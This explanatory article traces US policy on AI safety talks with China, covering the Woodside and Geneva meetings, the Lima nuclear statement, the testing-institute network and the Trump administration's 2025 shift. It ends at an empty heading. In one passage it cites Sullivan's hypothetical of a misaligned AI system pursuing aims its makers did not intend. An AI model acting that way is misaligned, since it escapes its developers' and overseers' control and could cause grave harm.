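# US government policy on AI safety talks with China, from Biden to Trump

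## The agreement to talk and the Geneva meeting, 2022 to May 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks between the United States and China on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which means preventing serious harm from the misuse, failure or loss of control of advanced AI systems. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Biden administration held no second round. The channel lapsed in 2025 under President Donald Trump, who then agreed with Xi in 2026 to open a new one. American officials have repeatedly had to decide whether to discuss AI with a rival at all and, if so, which topics to exclude.

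### Why the two governments had something to discuss

The case for talks starts from the fact that AI can cause harm outside the country where it was built. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that people anywhere can misuse a model to catastrophic effect, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Jake Sullivan (2026), Biden's national security adviser, gives a fuller list of risks in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Terrorists could use AI to paralyse infrastructure or design new bioweapons. Military systems that shorten decision times could set off an escalation that neither side wanted. In the longer term, a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could do grave harm without any human adversary directing it.

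Sullivan also explains why nuclear arms control is an awkward model for AI talks. Inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but it is much harder to count algorithms or find out everything they can do. The same AI system can help both a scientist and an army. In the United States, competing private companies build the technology, so the government does not control what it would be negotiating about. Sullivan concludes that the two governments should start early and expect slow progress.

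In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and the United States and China both signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration (China-US Focus, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024). About two dozen participants signed it, affirming the need to address the risks of AI (Han, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, 2024). The declaration did not create a separate channel for talks between the two governments.

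Diplomats distinguish between Track 1, or intergovernmental, dialogue, in which serving officials speak for their governments, and Track 2 dialogue, in which scholars, executives and former officials speak only for themselves. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can try out ideas while their governments keep "total deniability".

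Unofficial US-China meetings took up AI years before the official ones did. *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (DefenseScoop, 2024) describes one series that began discussing it around 2018, drawing on participants' accounts. Chinese participants liked to begin with broad principles, so the Americans had everyone play out specific scenarios. In one, an algorithm's error causes a weapon to kill a pilot from the other country, and the players found that no one would believe it was an accident. A participant also credited such meetings with helping to get AI onto the agenda of the Biden-Xi summit, saying that officials have to be comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to their leaders. The participant has an interest in making that claim, but the order of events is consistent with it.

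### The chip controls of October 2022

By then the Biden administration had already acted on Chinese AI through export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced two rules restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. It summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or for factories producing chips beyond set technical thresholds, such as logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If a Chinese company owned the factory, the Bureau would deny the licence by default. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

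The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons for the controls, arguing that Chinese forces used these chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up planning and run autonomous systems, and that the state used them for surveillance. Thea Kendler, a Commerce official, connected the rules to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. The law firm Covington (2022) traced the new approach to remarks made three weeks earlier by Sullivan, who later also made the case for dialogue.

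In August 2023 Biden also signed an order restricting American investment in China's AI industry (Keaten and Chan 2024). In October his administration imposed further limits on chips, which Dou (2024) describes as aimed at slowing Chinese AI development. Xi therefore came to the summit a month later with a new grievance about the technology Biden wanted to discuss.

### The Woodside summit

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. Each government publishes its own summary of such a meeting, called a readout, and the two have to be read together.

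The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders agree that their governments should hold talks to deal with the risks of advanced AI and make the technology safer. Biden also insists in the readout that the United States will keep preventing its advanced technologies from being used against its own security.

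*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that the presidents agreed to government talks on AI. It lists AI as a field for cooperation, alongside climate change and counternarcotics, but does not mention AI's risks or safety. According to the account, Xi complained at some length that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests, and asked Biden to lift the sanctions.

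The Americans had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, while the Chinese had agreed to talk about cooperation and still objected to the controls. Neither readout gives a date, an agenda or a lead agency for the talks. The summit's other results were more definite: a working group on fentanyl and other drugs, and the return of several named military channels. The Los Angeles Times later wrote, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Xi and the Chinese foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about a kind of red phone for AI emergencies, but neither readout mentions one.

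Biden nonetheless presented the expert discussions on AI as one of the day's three agreements, according to *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023). Critics told The Washington Times (2023) almost immediately that the United States could not trust a communist government on the subject. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, was less critical, calling the AI outcome "modest" in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023). He advised American officials to find out which Chinese agency they were dealing with, since the Cyberspace Administration wrote the domestic AI rules while the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain. He also advised them to aim for mutual understanding of the two countries' regulations before any binding agreement, because domestic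 rules were likely to do more than treaties to make AI systems safe.

### The Geneva meeting

Six months passed before the officials met. During that time, Han reported, the two sides discussed the agenda several times. The day before the meeting, the White House said the purpose was to exchange views on how each government understands the risks of advanced AI and tries to deal with them.

American officials stressed the meeting's limits when briefing the press. They wanted no joint statement and no "deliverables", as Breaking Defense reported in *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They would not discuss joint research on frontier AI. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one official said, referring mainly to the chip controls. The two sides would instead compare their domestic approaches, principles, and views on international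 governance. "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," an official told reporters, as quoted by Dou.

One official, Han records, justified holding talks on such terms by saying that third countries would take the American approach to AI more seriously if they saw the United States engaging with China on safety. Another official cited the Cold War in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), saying that the United States had a long history of talking to competitors about global security and that communication about critical AI risks could make the world safer even without agreement on much else.

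The meeting took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. Yang had been in Xi's delegation at Woodside (American Presidency Project, 2023). About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel (The Japan Times, 2024).

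The American delegates came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegates came from the Foreign Ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration) and the central economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission).

The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint statement. The table shows the White House readout beside the Chinese one. A Foreign Ministry department posted the Chinese readout on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it in full.

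| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety | Risks of AI, global governance, other matters of concern to each side |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China) | US "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| Global rules | Wider consensus that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy | A framework and standards, with the United Nations in the leading role |
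| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Keep carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Keaten and Chan reported that a US spokesperson, Adrienne Watson, did not explain what misuse of AI by China the American delegation had in mind, though they mentioned China's vast digital surveillance system as background. Before the meeting, a US official had complained more broadly that China was deploying AI across civilian, military and security bodies in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

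CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English version on the Chinese government's site, words the Chinese complaint more harshly, as "restrictions and repression". According to China-US Focus, the Chinese representatives tried to get the technology limits reversed and proposed joint research projects instead. American officials had publicly ruled out both before the meeting.

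China-US Focus attributes China's preference for the United Nations partly to a wish to keep American companies and the American government from dominating the rules, and partly to a wish to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. American officials cooperated in UN bodies but put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. The two governments had some common ground, since China had co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in March 2024, but the Geneva readouts record no narrowing of their disagreement. Geopolitechs summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome."

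### Whether the talks were about military AI

Neither government's readout of the Geneva meeting mentions military AI or lists a defence ministry among the participants. The official record therefore does not support the description in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), of a meeting that "focused on AI military applications". Breaking Defense noted that the American briefers grouped the meeting with civilian efforts on AI safety, including the Bletchley Declaration, and left out the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, which some 53 countries had joined but China had not.

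The meeting is most safely described as one about the risks of advanced AI in general, at which nuclear and military dangers came up. Officials had announced that they would raise China's military use of AI, and The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. The Chinese phrase about other matters of concern could also include military topics. But Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar whom Han interviewed beforehand, did not expect the talks to cover military uses in depth, and nothing either government published suggests that they did.

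### Whether the delegations were mismatched

The same Brookings commentary calls Geneva "a mismatch", and others describe it similarly. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Four people who attended told the Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to the controls. Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings and a former official, is blunter, calling the exercise "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings recording.

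This is only partly convincing as a claim about personnel. The Chinese list includes the internet regulator and the science ministry, which Sheehan had identified six months earlier as the two bodies to watch on AI. Both American leaders were policy officials, and one of the three American agencies, Commerce, administers the controls that the delegation had said it would not discuss. Neither readout names anyone below the leaders, so the public record cannot show how many engineers were on each side. Singer, who convenes Track 2 meetings between American and Chinese experts, may well know more about the delegations than the lists show.

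The mismatch of purpose is much better supported. It already appeared in the Woodside readouts, and a Chinese delegation of engineers alone, under the same instructions, would presumably have raised the same complaint. This also complicates the charge that nobody prepared. The two sides discussed the agenda in advance, and the Americans' public refusal to negotiate on technology controls suggests that they expected the complaint. They seem to have gone ahead knowing that the two governments wanted different things from the meeting.

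Defenders reply that a first meeting could hardly do more than compare how each government defines risk, which was what American officials had promised. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, a commentary published by RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, agrees that both countries had set low expectations and values the meeting as a precedent. Sullivan concedes that Geneva "didn't produce any significant results" but calls it an important step and says both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He does not name those areas, and neither readout lists any.

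The low expectations set for the meeting may also have been partly for show. The attendees who spoke to the Times recall that the American delegation arrived with high hopes and was disappointed, which is hard to reconcile with a goal as modest as exchanging definitions of risk. Still, if Chinese officials thought loss of control was too theoretical to discuss, the Americans had learned something about how those officials defined risk.

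Sullivan and Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva meeting, disagree about whether China's indifference to extreme AI risk was real. Sullivan thinks it largely was. In his view, Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities across the board, so extreme risks seemed abstract to them, and they tend to suspect a trap when the United States proposes limiting a capability. Remler doubts that Beijing was either uninterested in such powerful AI or ignorant of its dangers. More technical discussion might have changed minds if Sullivan is right, but it would have achieved little if, as Remler's view implies, Chinese officials already understood the American argument and had their own reasons for changing the subject.

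A second meeting would have helped to tell these apart and would have best supported the defence of Geneva as a first step, but neither readout had set a date for one. In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, still said that the United States wanted to continue. According to China-US Focus, he suggested that the two governments compare how they align advanced AI systems with human values. Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons that November, but their governments did not meet again in the Geneva format under Biden.

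## The nuclear statement and a safety network without China, May to December 2024

### The missing second session

Six weeks after Geneva, Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation, told a conference at the Council on Foreign Relations that the White House hoped to keep the channel open. He also disclosed that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at the Geneva talks, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Neither government's readout had mentioned this.

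In late August Sullivan held two days of talks near Beijing with Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister. According to the Chinese readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) lists AI safety among the topics but does not mention a second round, though Sullivan told reporters the next day that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). By the end of August both governments had publicly endorsed a second round, and neither had offered a date.

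Most explanations for why it never took place are indirect. Sullivan told The Times that Xi and Wang believed in some form of cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Singer writes that the idea of "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, failed in 2024. That presumably removed Beijing's main reason to hurry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes this to staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House aides ran the channel without technical bodies that had authority over advanced models. Staffing better explains why the channel did not outlive the Biden administration than why nobody met in the autumn of 2024.

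The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. Each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and both sides' readouts of the Lima summit in November mention this. The cooperation required little of either government, because Assembly resolutions are not binding and co-sponsors need not reveal anything about their own AI systems. But it gave the presidents some agreed language on AI to start from when they met.

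### The wording agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

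The presidents did not issue a joint document, so the Lima statement consists of matching sentences in separate readouts. The nuclear sentences are almost identical, a closer match than the two governments had managed at Woodside. China's first readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but leaves out AI's risks and the sentence on military AI. Less than four hours later, the Foreign Ministry posted a longer account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both. The first version may have been an abridgement.

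The words "prudent and responsible" came from China, which used them in a position paper on military AI submitted at the UN in December 2021. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, quotes the paper. The United States seems to have got its sentence on nuclear weapons alongside Chinese wording on other military uses of AI, though neither government has described this as a trade.

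### Why Beijing had held back

The Biden administration had wanted a nuclear statement a year earlier. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written shortly after the Woodside summit, says the Americans came away without even formal talks on the subject, only a plan for Sullivan to keep talking to Wang. The article suggests several reasons. The two countries had barely discussed military AI directly. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to nuclear decisions, so it was offering China nothing new. And people tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it, a bias called reactive devaluation.

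Other countries besides China had also hesitated. In February 2023 the United States had put a clause on human control of nuclear weapons into its draft declaration on military AI, but it removed the clause that November so that other states would sign.

American officials kept asking in public. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said Washington would welcome a pledge from China and Russia to match those of the United States, Britain and France (The Japan Times, 2024). China refused in Geneva two weeks later. In September a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control in nuclear matters. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China did not sign that either.

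Sullivan later wrote that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He cited China's general suspicion of American proposals and Russia's opposition to similar language in multilateral bodies, which meant an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. China was also expanding its nuclear forces. The Pentagon expected them to grow from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said in June that Beijing was reluctant to discuss anything that might limit this growth but might be willing to talk about AI.

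It is not clear what changed between September and November. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and did not explain further, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

The wording may explain why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul blueprint. In the blueprint, which appears in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the provision on human control covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A government that wanted AI to help inform its leaders in a nuclear crisis could accept the Lima wording much more easily. But Beijing may have objected to the forum as much as to the wording. Saalman notes that China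 also stayed out of REAIM's 2023 declaration, which dealt with safeguards and human oversight more generally, and has largely withheld support from Western-led forums on military AI.

### What the statement covers and leaves out

The Lima statement covers a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one step in a longer process. Before that decision, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, software and analysts judge whether it is real, and staff prepare options. Afterward, military units receive the order and carry it out. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an attack that was not happening, a president could order retaliation in response without departing from what Biden and Xi affirmed, because a human would still have controlled the decision.

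Early warning is therefore the most important omission, and China has growing reasons to use AI there. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, Beijing is developing early-warning systems that would support a launch-on-warning posture, in which a country fires before incoming missiles land. That leaves only minutes to interpret a lot of data, which makes automated processing attractive. Saalman finds signs of AI in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. The survey's American examples include diagnostics for nuclear command systems and maintenance planning for the B-52 bomber.

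The Lima statement also places no limit on using AI for targeting. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI could sift sensor data to find submarines and mobile land-based missiles, which countries rely on to survive a first strike. Chinese military writers worry about this use of AI.

Only the phrase "prudent and responsible" applies to conventional weapons, and it does not rule out any particular system. Some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which blurs the line between the two kinds of weapon. Saalman points out that the United States asks for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, which makes it harder to say what standard these missiles should meet.

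Later accounts have often made the agreement sound broader than it was. The Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, a term that normally includes warning systems and communications as well as the final order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025) interprets the agreement as covering the "authorization or execution" of a launch, but the agreement's text does not mention execution.

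States have no shared definition of "human control" or related terms such as "human-in-the-loop", according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025). Saalman adds that China has not made its own definition clear. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. This is vaguer than the Lima wording but does not withdraw it.

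The Lima readouts also provide no way to check compliance, such as inspections, data exchange or reporting. Verifying AI systems is hard, for reasons Sullivan has set out, but the governments did not attempt it here. RSIS (2025), a commentary from the Singapore school, calls both countries opaque about AI in nuclear command and warns of a "dangerous oversight gap". Saalman, however, finds that the United States publishes far more about the subject than China does.

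### Whether the statement was worth having

An obvious criticism of the statement is that both presidents promised something they were going to do anyway. The United States had made the same commitment two years earlier. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and he has since acknowledged that the statement can look like "low-hanging fruit". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that it was not a formal agreement, since neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The statement also lacks verification, so either government could change its policy without breaking a treaty and perhaps without the other finding out.

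This is right in military terms, but China probably did give something up diplomatically. If Beijing had thought it was giving up nothing, it is hard to see why it refused the sentence in Geneva and took a year to agree. By accepting it, China broke with Russia on the issue and conceded that it could discuss nuclear risk with Washington. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called the result a big victory for Biden because it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

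Sullivan defended the statement at the time by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be able to agree on almost nothing about either technology. He later called Lima "a breaking of the seal". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the statement the most significant advance from talks that otherwise produced modest results. MacCarthy and Schonander think it has little legal weight, but suggest it as a model for later understandings in which each government announces a restraint that it favours for its own reasons.

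The Lima meeting also showed that the two governments could agree on an AI risk without settling their dispute over chips. Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, and Biden defended it, yet both affirmed the nuclear statement. American officials had been trying to separate the two subjects since before Geneva. But the statement was one sentence that required no further action, so it is weak evidence that the separation would hold in talks about testing or restricting AI models, where the commercial stakes are much larger.

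### A testing network among partners

On 20 November, four days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the Biden administration opened a two-day meeting in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. According to the network's mission statement (2024), its ten founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and none came from China.

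The network's members described themselves as technical organisations. *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), from the American standards body ANSI, lists three areas of work: the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose systems that many products run on), and risk assessment for advanced AI. The United States was the network's first chair.

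At the network's launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the findings of the network's first joint testing exercise, and a joint statement on how to assess the risks of advanced systems. Institutes need to try out a common method in joint exercises before they can rely on each other's tests, because they can get different results from the same model if they word the questions or score the answers differently.

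Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had announced the network at an AI summit in Seoul in May, a week after the Geneva talks. Governments at the summit signed its founding document, a statement of intent on AI safety science. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy had signed and were potential members. In September, however, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would take the last place.

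### Why the network did not include China

The Biden administration thus chose to exclude China, even as Biden was talking to Xi. It launched the network, co-hosted its first meeting through the Commerce and State departments, and chaired it. The trade publication Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) called China "notable by its absence", since it had attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. MacCarthy and Schonander call the exclusion unfortunate, but neither source explains it.

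The closest thing to an official explanation for China's absence is that American officials had ruled out joint research on frontier AI when they set limits for the Geneva talks. The network existed to do joint technical work, which that limit would have excluded.

There is a practical case for drawing the line there. In advice for the 2026 talks, Singer suggests that the two countries compare how they organise red teams, the testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share the specialist biological knowledge that can go into a model. Partners who run the same dangerous-capability test on the same model will often need to share such details, which a government might reasonably do with Britain or Japan but not with a military rival.

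The administration was talking to China about shared dangers while building testing standards with its partners. One official had expected the talks to help the work on standards by making other countries more receptive to the American approach.

A second, weaker explanation is that in November 2024 China had no single government body comparable to the American or British institute. Chinese research organisations have since formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which they presented in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Asia Society classifies it as an emerging technical network and judged in 2026 that Beijing still lacked a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Technical work has moved faster. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of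 the American developer Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

The hosts could have included China even though it had no AI safety institute, because the network also admitted "government mandated offices", a category broad enough to cover part of a Chinese ministry.

The arrangement gave Chinese developers, the main competitors of the American ones, no stake in the methods the network was developing. Only the dialogue with Beijing could have made up for this, and it had no second meeting scheduled. Both efforts now depended on Trump, whose administration later renamed the American institute and the network. Asked in Lima whether the incoming administration would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan said he had received no assurances. He told The Times that during the transition he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue with China.

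## The talks lapse under a policy of winning the race, 2025

When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the two governments had not met in the Geneva format for eight months. In an interview published two days earlier in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sullivan said that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as governments had done for nuclear weapons. Axios compared the problem to climate change, because the United States could do everything right and still be in danger if China did not. Sullivan had already made the same case to Trump's team in private. He later told The Times that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem particularly interested.

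### How the Geneva channel ended

Chhabra and Center had led the American side in Geneva. Chhabra's role at the National Security Council ended with the Biden administration. Center's State Department office, which handled diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, lasted a few months longer. Marco Rubio, the new secretary of state, proposed a Bureau of Emerging Threats that would have built on its work, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In July, however, the department fired all five of the office's civil servants, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some Foreign Service officers stayed on without knowing what would happen to them.

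The department also broke up its cyber bureau and fired between nine and eleven of the bureau's staff. Fick had led the bureau when he spoke in favour of further AI talks in 2024. A spokesperson said that many of the offices being closed met needs that no longer applied. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical".

The firings probably did not end the talks, which had already been dormant for fourteen months. Sullivan's explanation is that the new administration did not want the dialogue. This is simpler than Asia Society's explanation, which blames the use of generalist diplomats, and it fits the evidence better. A channel run by technical staff might have been more likely to survive a change of administration. But the government's AI testing institute had technical staff and did survive, and Asia Society reports that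 the institute's officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

There is also little sign that Beijing tried to rescue the talks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says that an "originally scheduled" second round did not go ahead after Trump's return, although the leaders' consensus remained. China had promised the meeting only "at an appropriate time", so "scheduled" is too strong, and the paper does not describe any Chinese effort to set a date.

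Unofficial contacts continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* calls the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue the most durable of these, with twelve rounds since October 2019. It contrasts them with US-China climate cooperation, which depended on support from national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term, whereas research on AI governance had never had such support.

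*China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes the whole period as a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. By that count, the freeze began in May 2024, so its first eight months fell during Biden's presidency.

### The repeal of Biden's order

On his first day in office Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Among other things, it had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for a plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

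The repeal of Biden's order was a domestic decision, but it also affected any future talks. In Geneva the Americans had offered to compare the two countries' approaches to managing AI risk, and the order was central to the American approach. A delegation sent in early 2025 would have presented a policy of removing rules, and the administration did not publish its plan for what should replace them until July.

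### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance first presented the new policy to an international audience on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit, where the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration. Vance told the audience that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The transcript is in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

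Near the end he said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window, but focus matters". He mainly argued that too much caution would do more harm than too little. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. He was also suspicious of calls for safety rules because they often came from large companies that already led the market and stood to gain from regulations that smaller rivals could not afford.

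His remarks on regulation were mostly aimed at Europe, whose laws on online content and data protection he described as a burden on American firms. He said he wanted international rules that encouraged AI development instead of strangling it.

Vance said that some "authoritarian regimes", none of which he named, had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. He said the administration would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". He warned other governments that working with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term", citing subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. A country that accepted them, he said, was chaining itself to "an authoritarian master". The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation* called this a thinly veiled shot at China.

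Vance's warning was about buying technology from China, and nothing in his speech ruled out discussing accidents or misuse with its government. But he presented China only as a thief and an unreliable supplier, and did not suggest that it might face the same dangers from AI as the United States.

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign, but the other eight members of the testing network that the Biden administration had launched without China three months earlier did.

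The declaration committed its signatories to little on safety. It praised the earlier summits and the voluntary commitments made there, and called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to address the risks of AI. By refusing to sign, the United States gave up a show of agreement more than any working safety arrangement. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said at the summit that Beijing wanted to help set global rules, while other Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to AI.

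### The AI Action Plan

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Rubio, also acting national security adviser, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in an announcement (White House, 2025).

The last of the plan's three parts, on diplomacy and security, does not propose talks with China. It first recommends selling allies the full range of American AI technology, from chips and models to applications and standards, so that they do not come to depend on rivals.

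The section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" says that too many of the AI rules and strategies proposed by the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and other organisations promote burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan keeps the United States in these bodies and directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position there to argue for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

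The measures on export controls are more detailed:

- The government would explore using location features on advanced chips to check that they had not reached countries of concern.
- Commerce and the intelligence agencies would monitor where chips were being diverted, with more checks on buyers in high-risk countries.
- New controls would cover components of chipmaking machines, since existing rules mostly covered whole systems.
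- Allies that filled the gap left by American controls could face secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

Although Vance had said he was not in Paris to discuss safety, the plan kept a good deal of what Biden's officials would have called safety work. It warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it tells the government to work with developers to test models for these dangers. It calls for research on how AI systems work and how to control them, and for preparations for AI failures in critical services. It would also require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

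Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the testing section on the day the plan appeared. He added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out (Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*).

The plan justifies testing on the grounds that American developers are ahead, so the dangers found in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The administration concluded that it needed to understand these dangers for national defence. But if China will soon have the same dangerous capabilities, the United States also has a reason to care how well Chinese developers test and secure them. Sullivan made a similar argument in January 2026, writing that neither country could safely race ahead without discussing the risks with the other.

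### The renamed institute and network

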